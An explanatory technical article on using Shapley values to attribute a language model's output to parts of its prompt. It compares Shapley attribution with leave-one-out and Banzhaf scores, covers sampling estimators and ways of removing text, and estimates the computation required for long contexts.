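# The cost of Shapley attribution for language model prompts and long contexts

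## What Shapley attribution measures in a language model

Shapley attribution divides the credit for a language model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose someone gives a model forty retrieved passages and a question, gets an answer, and wants to know which passages the answer came from. The method reruns the model with different passages missing, records how its behavior changes, and combines the results into one score per passage. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for combining them in the early 1950s, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of the passages, so each extra passage doubles the number of runs.

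*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the text that led a model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports the statement. Shapley attribution is contributive, so a high score is not evidence that the answer is right. For example, when a model misreads a passage and writes something false that nothing in the prompt supports, a corroborative method finds no text, but a contributive method should identify the misread passage.

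### How a model processes and scores text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. A response of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 steps, which must run in order because each step uses the token picked in the previous one.

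Scoring a text that already exists is much quicker. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes next-token probabilities at every position of a text at once. One run over the prompt and the response together (a *forward pass*) therefore yields the probability of each response token given everything before it. The probability of the whole response $R = r_1, \dots, r_T$ is the product

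$$p(R \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} p(r_j \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}).$$

If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.36. For long responses the product becomes tiny, so researchers usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Many attribution methods hold the original response fixed and compute how probable it would have been under an altered prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate a new response.

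Some of the computation in a forward pass can be reused in later passes. In each layer, a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value (unrelated to the value function below). Each of the layer's parallel attention heads compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, converts the results into attention weights, and uses those weights to sum the value vectors. Because later tokens have no effect, two inputs with the same opening have identical keys and values throughout that opening, as *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) points out. Software can store these in a *key-value cache* and reuse them without changing the result beyond rounding error. The inputs must match from the first token. If a prompt consists of passages A, B and C in that order, the stored keys and values for A and B remain usable after C is deleted,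 but deleting A makes those for B and C unusable, even though their wording has not changed.

### Players, coalitions and the value function

In the terms of game theory, a *player* is a unit of the input that receives a score: a token, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. A *coalition* is the set of players left in the prompt for one run of the model. A *mask* is a coalition written as a list of ones and zeros. With passages A, B and C, for example, the mask 101 keeps A and C and removes B. With $d$ players there are $2^d$ masks.

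The *value function* $v$ turns the model's behavior on a coalition $S$ into one number, $v(S)$. A common choice is the log-probability of the original response when only the players in $S$ remain. The *target* is the part of the output being explained, which may be the full response, one sentence or a single token. Different value functions give different scores for the same prompt and model, so a Shapley value means little unless the reader knows $v$.

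Player $i$'s *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. It depends on who is already there. A passage that supplies a missing fact adds a lot, and the same passage adds nothing if another one has already supplied that fact. Shapley's way around this was to average. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the definition takes two lines: line the players up in a random order, all orders being equally likely, and give each player the expected marginal contribution to the players ahead of it. Written over coalitions, with $N$ for the set of all $d$ players, this is

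$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, explain the factorials by counting orders of arrival. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and everyone else can arrive after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders. The fraction is therefore the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

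### A game with three passages

Suppose a model is asked when a contract expires. Passage A contains the rule that it expires thirty days after signing, and passages B and C each contain the signing date. The model needs A and at least one of B and C. For simplicity, let $v$ be 1 when the model can answer correctly and 0 when it cannot. Then $v$ is 1 for the coalitions AB, AC and ABC, and 0 for the other five.

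A, B and C can be added in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the answer becomes available when B is added, so B gets the 1. In the order A, C, B, the 1 goes to C. In the other four orders, at least one of the dates is already present when A is added, so A gets the 1. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

Shapley's 1967 paper describes the same game using gloves. Some traders own a left glove and others own a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. When one side of the market has one glove and the other has two, Shapley's table gives .667 to the owner of the scarce glove and .167 to each of the other two. Shapley noted that under competitive pricing the good in oversupply would sell for nothing, whereas the Shapley value gives its owners a little. The duplicated signing date is like the glove in oversupply,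 so each copy still gets a little credit.

Mitchell and colleagues list four properties of the Shapley value, and no other scoring rule has all of them:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with every player gone.
- *Symmetry*: two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- *Null player*: a player that never changes $v$ gets zero.
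- *Linearity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Economists usually set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero because a group with no members earns nothing. But a language model still assigns some probability to the answer when every passage is removed, so Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, measure from the empty prompt. The efficiency rule above follows that convention. If the model had memorized the contract's expiry date in training, $v(\emptyset)$ would already be high and little would be left to divide among the passages.

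Naudot and colleagues also show how efficiency can fail. If the software samples a new answer each time it evaluates a coalition $S$, $v(S)$ can have one value where it is added in the sum and another where it is subtracted, so the terms may not cancel. Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it makes the terms cancel again. Scoring a fixed response avoids the problem because it involves no sampling.

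They set linearity aside because they never add games together, but it is useful when $v$ is a log-probability. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a passage's Shapley value for the whole response equals the sum of its values for the individual tokens. Adding token-level scores therefore gives sentence-level scores, as long as the original response stays fixed and the masks are the same.

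### Leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values

Two other scores appear throughout the literature on prompts, often in place of the Shapley value because they take less computation. The *leave-one-out score* is the drop in $v$ when player $i$ leaves the full prompt, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The *Banzhaf value* is a player's marginal contribution averaged with equal weight over all coalitions of the other players.

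All three are averages of marginal contributions and differ only in the weights, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, and *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) set out. Here $s$ is the number of players already in the coalition:

| Score | Weight on each coalition of size $s$ | A | B | C | Sum |
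|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1 / \bigl(d\binom{d-1}{s}\bigr)$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s = d-1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{d-1}$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The weights look much alike with three players but not with a hundred. With a hundred, the Shapley value gives one percent of its weight to each coalition size from 0 to 99, so nearly empty prompts count as much as nearly full ones. The Banzhaf value puts about 95 percent of its weight on coalitions of 40 to 59 players, because most subsets are about half full. Leave-one-out scores depend only on the full prompt and the 99-player coalitions made by removing one player.

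Leave-one-out is the right score for measuring the effect of deleting one passage and keeping everything else. In the contract example, deleting either B or C alone changes nothing, so their scores of zero are correct. The zeros mislead only if a reader takes them to mean that B and C can both be deleted, which would destroy the answer. Retrieved text often contains duplicated facts, so this is a serious weakness if the goal is to find everything the answer depends on. The leave-one-out scores in this example add up to 1, but that isn't guaranteed. In a two-player game from Naudot and colleagues, the answer needs both players, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1 and the sum is 2, twice the game's total value.

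The Banzhaf value measures how much a passage matters on average when each of the other passages is independently present with probability 1/2. B's Banzhaf value is 1/4 because B matters only when A is present and C is absent. The Shapley value is meant for dividing up a total. A statement such as "passage A accounts for two thirds of the effect" requires scores that add up to the effect, and of the three measures, only Shapley always provides them. However, B's Shapley value of 1/6 does not correspond to any single deletion that someone could test.

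Researchers disagree about how much efficiency, the adding-up property, matters. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), which scores training examples rather than passages, relays the argument that efficiency is inessential when people use only the ranking, because multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. That argument seems to hold for finding the five most influential passages, but not for reporting each passage's share of the total. The paper also proves that, among scores that keep the other three properties, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in $v$ before two clearly distinguishable players can swap places. The noise in that work came from random variation in training. Scoring a fixed response with a fixed model produces almost no noise, so the result matters more when $v$ depends on freshly sampled answers.

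### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Nobody evaluates all $2^d$ coalitions for a long prompt, and two general-purpose estimators are the usual reference points. The first, *permutation sampling*, follows the definition directly. It draws a random order, starts from the empty coalition, adds the players one at a time, and records the change in $v$ at each step. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, one pass through an order takes $d+1$ evaluations and yields a marginal contribution for every player, because consecutive steps share an evaluation. The changes in each pass add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after even a single order. Individual estimates can still be far off. In the contract game, the order A, B, C on its own gives scores of 0, 1 and 0. Averaging over $n$ orders gives an unbiased estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$,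 so halving the error takes four times as many orders. With a hundred orders, the standard error on A's score of 2/3 would be about 0.05. The technique dates back to at least 1960, when Mann and Shapley used Monte Carlo sampling on voting games modeled on the US electoral college.

*KernelSHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gets the same values by regression. It fits a *surrogate*, a simple function that predicts $v$ from the mask, of the additive form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if player $i$ stays and 0 if it goes. The fit minimizes squared error, with each mask that keeps $|z|$ players weighted by

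$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which in practice forces the surrogate to match $v$ exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that when the regression includes all masks, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. This can be checked by hand in the contract game, where the six masks other than the empty and full ones each have weight 1/3 and least squares returns 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For larger games, the software samples masks with probability proportional to their weight and solves the regression on the sample. With a hundred players, it draws a coalition of size 1 about 25 times as often as one of size 50. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could not establish whether the sampled version is unbiased, but nearly all of its error in their experiments on small tabular datasets was variance.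 They reduced the variance by pairing every sampled mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the players that the sampled mask removes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the regression also inherits every assumption built into $v$, regardless of how many samples are drawn.

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers who propose a method that needs less computation have to show that its scores still match some standard. Papers often call this match "faithfulness", but they calculate it in several different ways.

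*R-squared on unseen masks* tests a surrogate's predictions. The researcher draws masks that played no part in the fit, runs the model on them, and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \bigl(\hat v(z) - v(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(v(z) - \bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar v$ the mean of $v$ over the test masks. A perfect surrogate gets 1, a constant guess at the mean gets 0, and a worse one goes negative. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use 10,000 random masks per example. On all eight masks of the contract game, with the best constant term for each set of scores, the Banzhaf values reach 0.73, the Shapley values 0.71 and the leave-one-out scores 0.53. Banzhaf values come out ahead by construction, because they are the least-squares fit when every mask counts equally. No additive surrogate can do better than 0.73 here. The shortfall is due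 to *interaction*, an effect of several players together that is not the sum of their separate effects: A alone is worth nothing, and so is B alone, yet together they produce the answer.

The *top-k drop* is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scored players. A bigger fall means that the method found players that affect the response more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe that for $k = 1$ no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores computed on the log-probability, because those scores are the same drops that the measure uses. The measure depends only on which players are in the top $k$, so all three sets of scores tie at $k = 1$ in the contract game, where they all rank A first.

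To compute the *linear datamodeling score*, a researcher removes random sets of players, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the remaining players, and takes the Spearman rank correlation between those predictions and the actual probabilities of the response. The score therefore measures how well the predictions are ordered, not how large their errors are. Park and colleagues devised it for tracing model behavior to training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to prompts. Over the eight masks of the contract game, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both get 0.86 because they rank the coalitions in the same order, and the leave-one-out scores get 0.77. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score as the field's existing measures.

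*Mean average precision* comes from search engines and here compares a ranking that takes little compute with one that takes much more. Liu and colleagues first compute exact leave-one-out scores on the large model and use a statistical outlier test to pick out the few sources with unusually high scores. Then they go down the faster method's ranking. At each position that holds one of those sources, they calculate what fraction of the list so far consists of such sources, and they average the fractions. If there are two such sources, at ranks 1 and 4, the fractions are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. They report the mean over all test examples. A high figure shows agreement with leave-one-out, but it is weak evidence about Shapley values when the prompt contains repeated information, because passages like B and C have leave-one-out scores of zero and so are never among the sources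 the faster method has to find.

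## Choosing the output to explain and the way to remove text

The estimators and the measures of agreement all take the value function $v$ as given. To score a real prompt, one must first define $v$ by choosing which number to compute from the model's output and what counts as removing a passage.

### Turning the output into a number

For a written answer, the output to explain is usually the log-probability of the original response, which takes one forward pass per coalition to compute. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) averages the log-probability over the response tokens instead of summing it. Averaging only rescales the scores for any one response, but it makes long and short responses easier to compare.

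If the target is a single sentence, the earlier part of the response stays in the input, where it can hide a passage's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's birth year in one sentence and his age in the next. The passage containing the birth year may score close to zero for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. The problem is probably larger for models that write out their reasoning before answering, since the reasoning can restate whole passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) scores parts of the reasoning as players alongside the context, which at least shows when the answer relied on the reasoning.

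When the answer is a label, the number to explain can be the label's *logit*, the raw score that the model gives an option before converting scores to probabilities. Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class for movie reviews. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, subtract the probability that a financial statement is negative from the probability that it is positive, which gives a number from −1 to 1. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compare the chosen label with the runner-up, so their scores explain why the model chose one over the other.

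The alternative is to let the model answer each masked prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. This takes much longer, because the model must write a new response for each coalition instead of scoring the old one in a single pass. It is also noisy. Sampled answers can violate the efficiency axiom, as Naudot and colleagues showed, and even if the software always picks the most probable token, a small change to the prompt can change an early word and therefore the wording of the rest of the answer. Regeneration handles the birth-year case better, because without the passage the new answer would probably omit both the year and the age.

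Some users can't choose to explain a fixed response, because scoring one requires the model's probabilities for tokens that the user supplies, and many proprietary models return only text. They can still explain one-word answers if the interface reports probabilities for the words the model generates. Kang and colleagues used the logit of the word "true" to explain the answers of GPT-4o mini, a closed model, to an altered trolley problem that it got wrong 92.1 percent of the time. A user could reword an open question as true-or-false to use this method, but the scores would then apply to the reworded prompt.

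Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several similarity measures that can be used when only the model's text is available. One is the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. BERTScore matches the answers word by word using such vectors, BARTScore uses a second model to compute how probable the original answer is given the new one, and an entailment model estimates whether one answer implies the other. On summarization and question answering, log-probability ranked the input units noticeably differently from all of these. Its rankings also performed well when the researchers removed the top units and measured how much the answer changed with BERTScore or BARTScore, so they recommend log-probability wherever it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

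In their survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, significantly more participants thought that BERTScore explained the summaries better than log-probability did. The survey measured how convincing the highlighted text looked, and participants could not check it against the model's behavior.

Another option is to use a judge's score, where a second model rates each new answer for correctness or quality. This score measures whether a passage improved the answer, so it is suited to valuing retrieved documents.

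### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) is an early example of regeneration. The players are the tokens or words of the prompt. The model writes a new answer for each mask, and $v$ is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the new answer and the original. A TF-IDF vector records how often each word occurs in a text, with less weight on words that are common across texts. It doesn't represent meaning, so a correct paraphrase can count as very different from the original. An answer that changes an expiry date from 3 June to 4 June counts as almost the same, because nearly all its words match.

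The masks always include the $n$ that remove a single token, plus a random sample of the rest. A token's score is the average similarity over the masks that keep it minus the average over the masks that remove it, and a final step normalizes the scores. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call these Shapley values, but the formula lacks Shapley's weights. It gives the Banzhaf value when every mask is included. With only the single-removal masks, each score equals a constant minus $\frac{n}{n-1}$ times the similarity after removing that token, so the ranking is the same as for leave-one-out scores. In the contract game, this single-removal version gives passage A a score of 1 and passages B and C −1/2 each before normalization, although neither B nor C ever makes the answer worse. For sample sizes in between, the quantity being estimated depends on the number of random masks.

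The first TokenSHAP experiment tested whether random words inserted into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the model Llama 3 rated the words directly, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores carry no information about the words, so their gap should be about zero. Chance or the normalization could therefore account for about half of the TokenSHAP gap. The paper does not give the number of prompts.

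The second experiment compared estimates from a sample of masks with values computed from all masks. Agreement was fairly stable for small samples as long as they included the single-removal masks, and it improved once the sample reached 40 percent of all masks. For a 20-token prompt, 40 percent is about 420,000 generated answers, so on anything longer than a short sentence, a practical run of TokenSHAP is close to leave-one-out.

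### Ways to remove text

The simplest way to remove text is to delete it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do with sentences. The text after the deletion moves up, and words that refer back to earlier text can end up referring to the wrong thing. In their example, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. Deleting whole passages rarely causes this problem, but deleting single words often makes the text ungrammatical.

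A placeholder, such as a mask token or a neutral phrase, keeps later text in position if it has as many tokens as the text it replaces. It also signals to the model that something is missing. Models like BERT are trained to fill in mask tokens, but a model trained only to predict the next token may have had none in its training data.

Replacing text with other text keeps the grammar intact, but the scores then depend on the replacement. Chen and Guo explain why FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, gives 0.94 to a sentence in which a company reports strong earnings for the quarter. FinBERT gives −0.04 to their baseline sentence, in which the company reports a financial statement for the year. Shapley attribution splits the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the phrase about the quarter. The 0.05 is the effect of writing "earnings" instead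 of "financial statement", and a baseline of "losses" would presumably give "earnings" a much larger score.

Some researchers let a language model choose the replacement. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that fills each gap with BERT's guesses and found no evidence, on six metrics and three datasets, that it beats leave-one-out with plain deletion. If a word is easy to guess, BERT puts the same word back, so the word scores near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

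Blocking attention leaves the text in place and prevents other tokens from attending to it. Positions don't change, but the method requires access to the model's internals. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry block the removed tokens in every layer and every attention head. The block has to apply to all later tokens, not just the response, because otherwise information from the removed passage could reach the response through a later one.

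None of these methods removes information that also appears elsewhere. If another passage repeats it, the two passages share the credit, as B and C did. But if the question or the fixed part of the response repeats it, it is present in every coalition, including the empty one, and no passage gets credit for it. Deleting or masking tokens can also change the model's internal representation of the tokens that remain, as *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) notes.

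### The objection that masked prompts are unnatural

A prompt with half its words missing looks like nothing a model normally reads, so a drop in $v$ might reflect confusion instead of lost information. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how unusual such inputs are for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. They removed 10 to 50 percent of the tokens from movie-review sentences, choosing those that an attribution method had ranked highest. An altered sentence counted as unnatural if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods:

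| Removal | Unnatural inputs, model fine-tuned on the task | Unnatural inputs, general instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Fluent text from an editing model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The last column matters more here, because most people who want attributions use general models. On the general model, the ranking of attribution methods also changed with the type of removal, except among the three editing models, which broadly agreed. However, those models write text intended to flip the label, so they add contrary evidence as well as removing the original. The test is also harsh, since it removes up to half the words from short sentences, whereas removing one of 40 retrieved passages leaves an ordinary prompt.

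Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the confusion objection fails for a single trained model, because the change in input clearly caused the change in prediction. They object instead that people expect scores to reflect what the model learned from data, while its behavior on unfamiliar input depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Suppose a classifier is trained only on single words and never sees a mask token. Every masking score then compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask token, about which the training data taught it nothing.

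They also tested five removal methods on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They used accuracy after random removal as a sign of how familiar the input was to the model. Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention, and filling gaps with a language model's predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. These results are nearly the reverse of the Gemma results. The two studies measure different things, but BERT's training with mask tokens probably explains part of the difference. Advice about masking BERT may therefore not carry over to a chat model.

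Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs as well. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on unmasked text by 0.7 points on average. But the attribution scores then describe the retrained model, so they don't help someone who needs to explain a model already in use.

A more practical reply is to choose the removal that matches the user's question. Someone who asks what the model would have written if the search engine had missed a passage should delete that passage, and any resulting confusion is part of the answer. Someone who asks what would have happened if the contract had given another date should replace the date. This reply works well for leave-one-out scores but less well for Shapley values, which give as much total weight to nearly empty prompts as to nearly full ones. Every score is therefore affected by prompts such as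 a contract with 38 of its 40 passages missing, which few users would ask about.

### Facts the model already knows

A passage can score near zero even when it states the answer and the model reads it there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that this happens when the model learned the fact in training. Suppose a prompt's only passage names the capital of Australia, and the answer "Canberra" has probability 0.99 with the passage and 0.95 without it. The passage's score is $\ln(0.99/0.95)$, or about 0.04. A passage that raises the probability of a private contract's signing date from 0.001 to 0.9 scores 6.8. The score of 0.04 correctly reflects the small effect of deleting the passage, since the model would almost certainly have answered "Canberra" anyway, but it is not evidence that the model ignored the passage.

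The size of this effect depends on the scale of $v$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their surrogate to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the response. On that scale the two passages score 1.7 and 9.1, so the Canberra passage's score rises from less than 1 percent of the other's to 18 percent. For a long response, $p$ is tiny, so the two scales nearly coincide.

To check whether the model uses the passage, one can change "Canberra" to "Sydney" in it and see whether the answer changes to match. Another option is to build prior knowledge into the value function. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, scores how far each player moves the prediction toward the answer suggested by the text alone. A second version of the score measures movement toward the correct answer instead. The two scores for a player can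 agree or conflict, depending on whether the text-only guess is right.

### One prompt under two value functions

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks how many days a contract lasts after it is signed. The prompt contains the original contract, which says 30, and a later amendment, which says 60. The model wrongly answers 30. Each number is one token.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "30" | Probability of "60" |
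|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Contract only | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Amendment only | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Let $v$ be the log-probability of the model's answer, "30". Adding the contract to the empty prompt raises $v$ by $\ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.50$, and adding it after the amendment raises $v$ by $\ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48$. The contract's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 1.99, and the same calculation gives the amendment −0.90. Now let $v$ be the log-probability of the correct answer, "60". The contract gets −1.28 and the amendment gets 2.53, so the amendment now ranks above the contract.

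The first pair of scores is for explaining why the model wrote 30, and the second is for deciding which document helps it answer correctly. Computing both pairs takes no more forward passes than computing one, because each pass gives the probability of every possible next token.

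## Counting the model runs and the computation

For a given value function, the computation required for an attribution is the number of masks times the average computation required to run the model on one masked prompt. A longer prompt increases both numbers because it has more players and leaves more text to process in each run.

### How many runs each method takes

Exact enumeration takes $2^d$ runs for $d$ players if the software stores each result. Naudot and colleagues count about $d \cdot 2^d$ runs if the software evaluates every marginal contribution from scratch. Exact enumeration is practical for a handful of players. Chen and Guo give the example of the risk section of a company's annual filing, with its headings as players. Among S&P 500 companies, the section averages 13.5 pages but only five headings, so 32 runs are enough. With forty passages as players, exact enumeration would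 take more than a trillion runs.

Leave-one-out takes $d+1$ runs, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. Permutation sampling takes $d-1$ new runs for each random order, plus two runs shared by all orders, for the empty and the full prompt. The number of orders is hard to choose. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few orders give poor results and many take too much computation, especially when the context is long.

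With regression on sampled masks, the user chooses the number of runs. The fit has one unknown for each of the $d$ players, so without further assumptions it needs at least about $d$ masks. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* reports that an accurate estimate may need thousands of runs per input. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measures how adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers, used 200 masks for 100 adjectives. That was enough to detect the adjectives with large effects, but the study used 285 questions, while someone explaining a single prompt has only one. Even with only 200 masks, the study took about 1,425,000 model calls across five models.

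Naudot and colleagues also describe a way to limit the exponent. They compute exact Shapley values inside a window of neighboring players, hold everything outside the window fixed, and average each player's scores over the windows that contain it. Four hundred sentences in 40 separate windows of ten would take about 41,000 runs. The resulting scores are not the Shapley values of the full game. In the contract example, suppose passages B and C fall in different windows and the text outside a window stays in the prompt. Then C is always present when the method scores B, so B gets zero, as it does under leave-one-out.

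### What one run costs

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Liu and colleagues use this estimate, which comes to $2P\ell$ operations for a model with $P$ parameters reading $\ell$ tokens. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which grow with the square of the length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) includes them. For a model with $L$ layers of width $w$, the total is

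$$C(\ell) \approx 2P\ell + 2Lw\ell^2.$$

*CWM* (2025), the report on a code-generation model, derives the second term step by step. In each layer, comparing queries with keys takes $2w\ell^2$ operations and summing the value vectors takes another $2w\ell^2$. The total then halves, because tokens attend only to earlier ones. (The figure in that report is three times as large because it also covers the backward pass used in training.)

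Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers of width 8,192. For a model with these dimensions, the attention term adds 9 percent to the computation in a 10,000-token pass. It equals the first term at about 107,000 tokens and is more than nine times as large at a million. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats the attention term as relatively small for contexts shorter than twelve times the model's width. That limit seems high, since the same formula makes the two terms about equal at that length.

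### A prompt of 400 sentences

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model processes a prompt of 400 sentences with 25 tokens each. This estimate ignores the question, the response and the attention term. One pass over all 10,000 tokens takes $2 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times 10^4 = 1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations. Leave-one-out adds 400 passes over 9,975 tokens each, for a total of about $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. In permutation sampling, the coalitions grow from empty to the full prompt, so the average run processes half the text. A hundred permutations therefore require about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

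To convert this to GPU-hours, we assume that each GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak that Nvidia states for its H100 chip at 16-bit precision. At that rate, the full pass takes 3.5 GPU-seconds. The last two columns give the same calculation with all 10,000 tokens as players.

| Method | Runs, 400 sentences | Operations | GPU-hours | Operations, tokens as players | GPU-hours, tokens as players |
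|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 401 | $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.39 | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 9.7 |
| Regression, two masks per player | 802 | $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.39 | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 9.7 |
| 100 permutations | 39,902 | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 19.4 | $7.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 486 |
| Exact enumeration | $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{135}$ | – | – | – |

Writing a 200-token answer to this prompt takes about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, nearly all of them for reading the prompt. Leave-one-out therefore takes about 400 times as many operations, and 100 permutations take about 20,000 times as many. These figures assume that every run starts from scratch. Reusing stored keys and values would roughly halve the computation for leave-one-out.

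The regression can use twice as many masks as leave-one-out for the same amount of computation, because each of its masks keeps only half the text on average. With two observations per unknown, its estimates are likely to be noisy, whereas leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing each piece of text.

A hundred permutations are also too few to estimate small scores precisely. Suppose a sentence adds 1 to $v$ in one percent of permutations and nothing in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.01, and the standard error after 100 permutations is also about 0.01. That is precise enough to find a sentence that accounts for a third of the answer, but not to rank the hundreds of sentences that contribute a little.

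Splitting the same text into tokens instead of sentences multiplies the number of players, and so the computation, by 25. Token-level leave-one-out takes half as much computation as 100 permutations over sentences. Doubling the length of the text doubles both the number of sentences and the length of each run, so leave-one-out or a fixed number of permutations takes four times as much computation.

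The attention term makes this worse for very long prompts. At 10,000 tokens, it adds 9 percent to the computation for leave-one-out and only about 6 percent for permutations, since many of their coalitions are short. But for a million-token prompt of 40,000 sentences, leave-one-out would take about 3,900 GPU-hours without the attention term and 40,000 with it.

### One set of masks for a whole response

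If the response is fixed, explaining each of its sentences separately, rather than the response as a whole, takes almost no extra computation, because every masked run already scores all of its tokens. A 20-sentence answer to the 400-sentence prompt yields 20 attributions from the same 401 runs. This doesn't work if the model regenerates the response for each masked prompt, because a new answer may have no sentence that corresponds to, say, the original's seventh.

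Many methods that work inside the model also fail to share computation across targets, because they were designed to explain a single output token. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a method must run $M$ times to explain a span of $M$ tokens. It reports that Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, can take more than ten hours to explain one 5,000-token response. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines its scores for one target token at a time, and each score requires second derivatives of the model's output as well as masked runs.

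One remedy is to explain only the response's total score. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with all the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text token. A single backward pass through the network then divides the difference between the two scores among the replaced tokens. This takes a handful of passes regardless of the number of players, but attributing each sentence of the response separately would require a backward pass per sentence.

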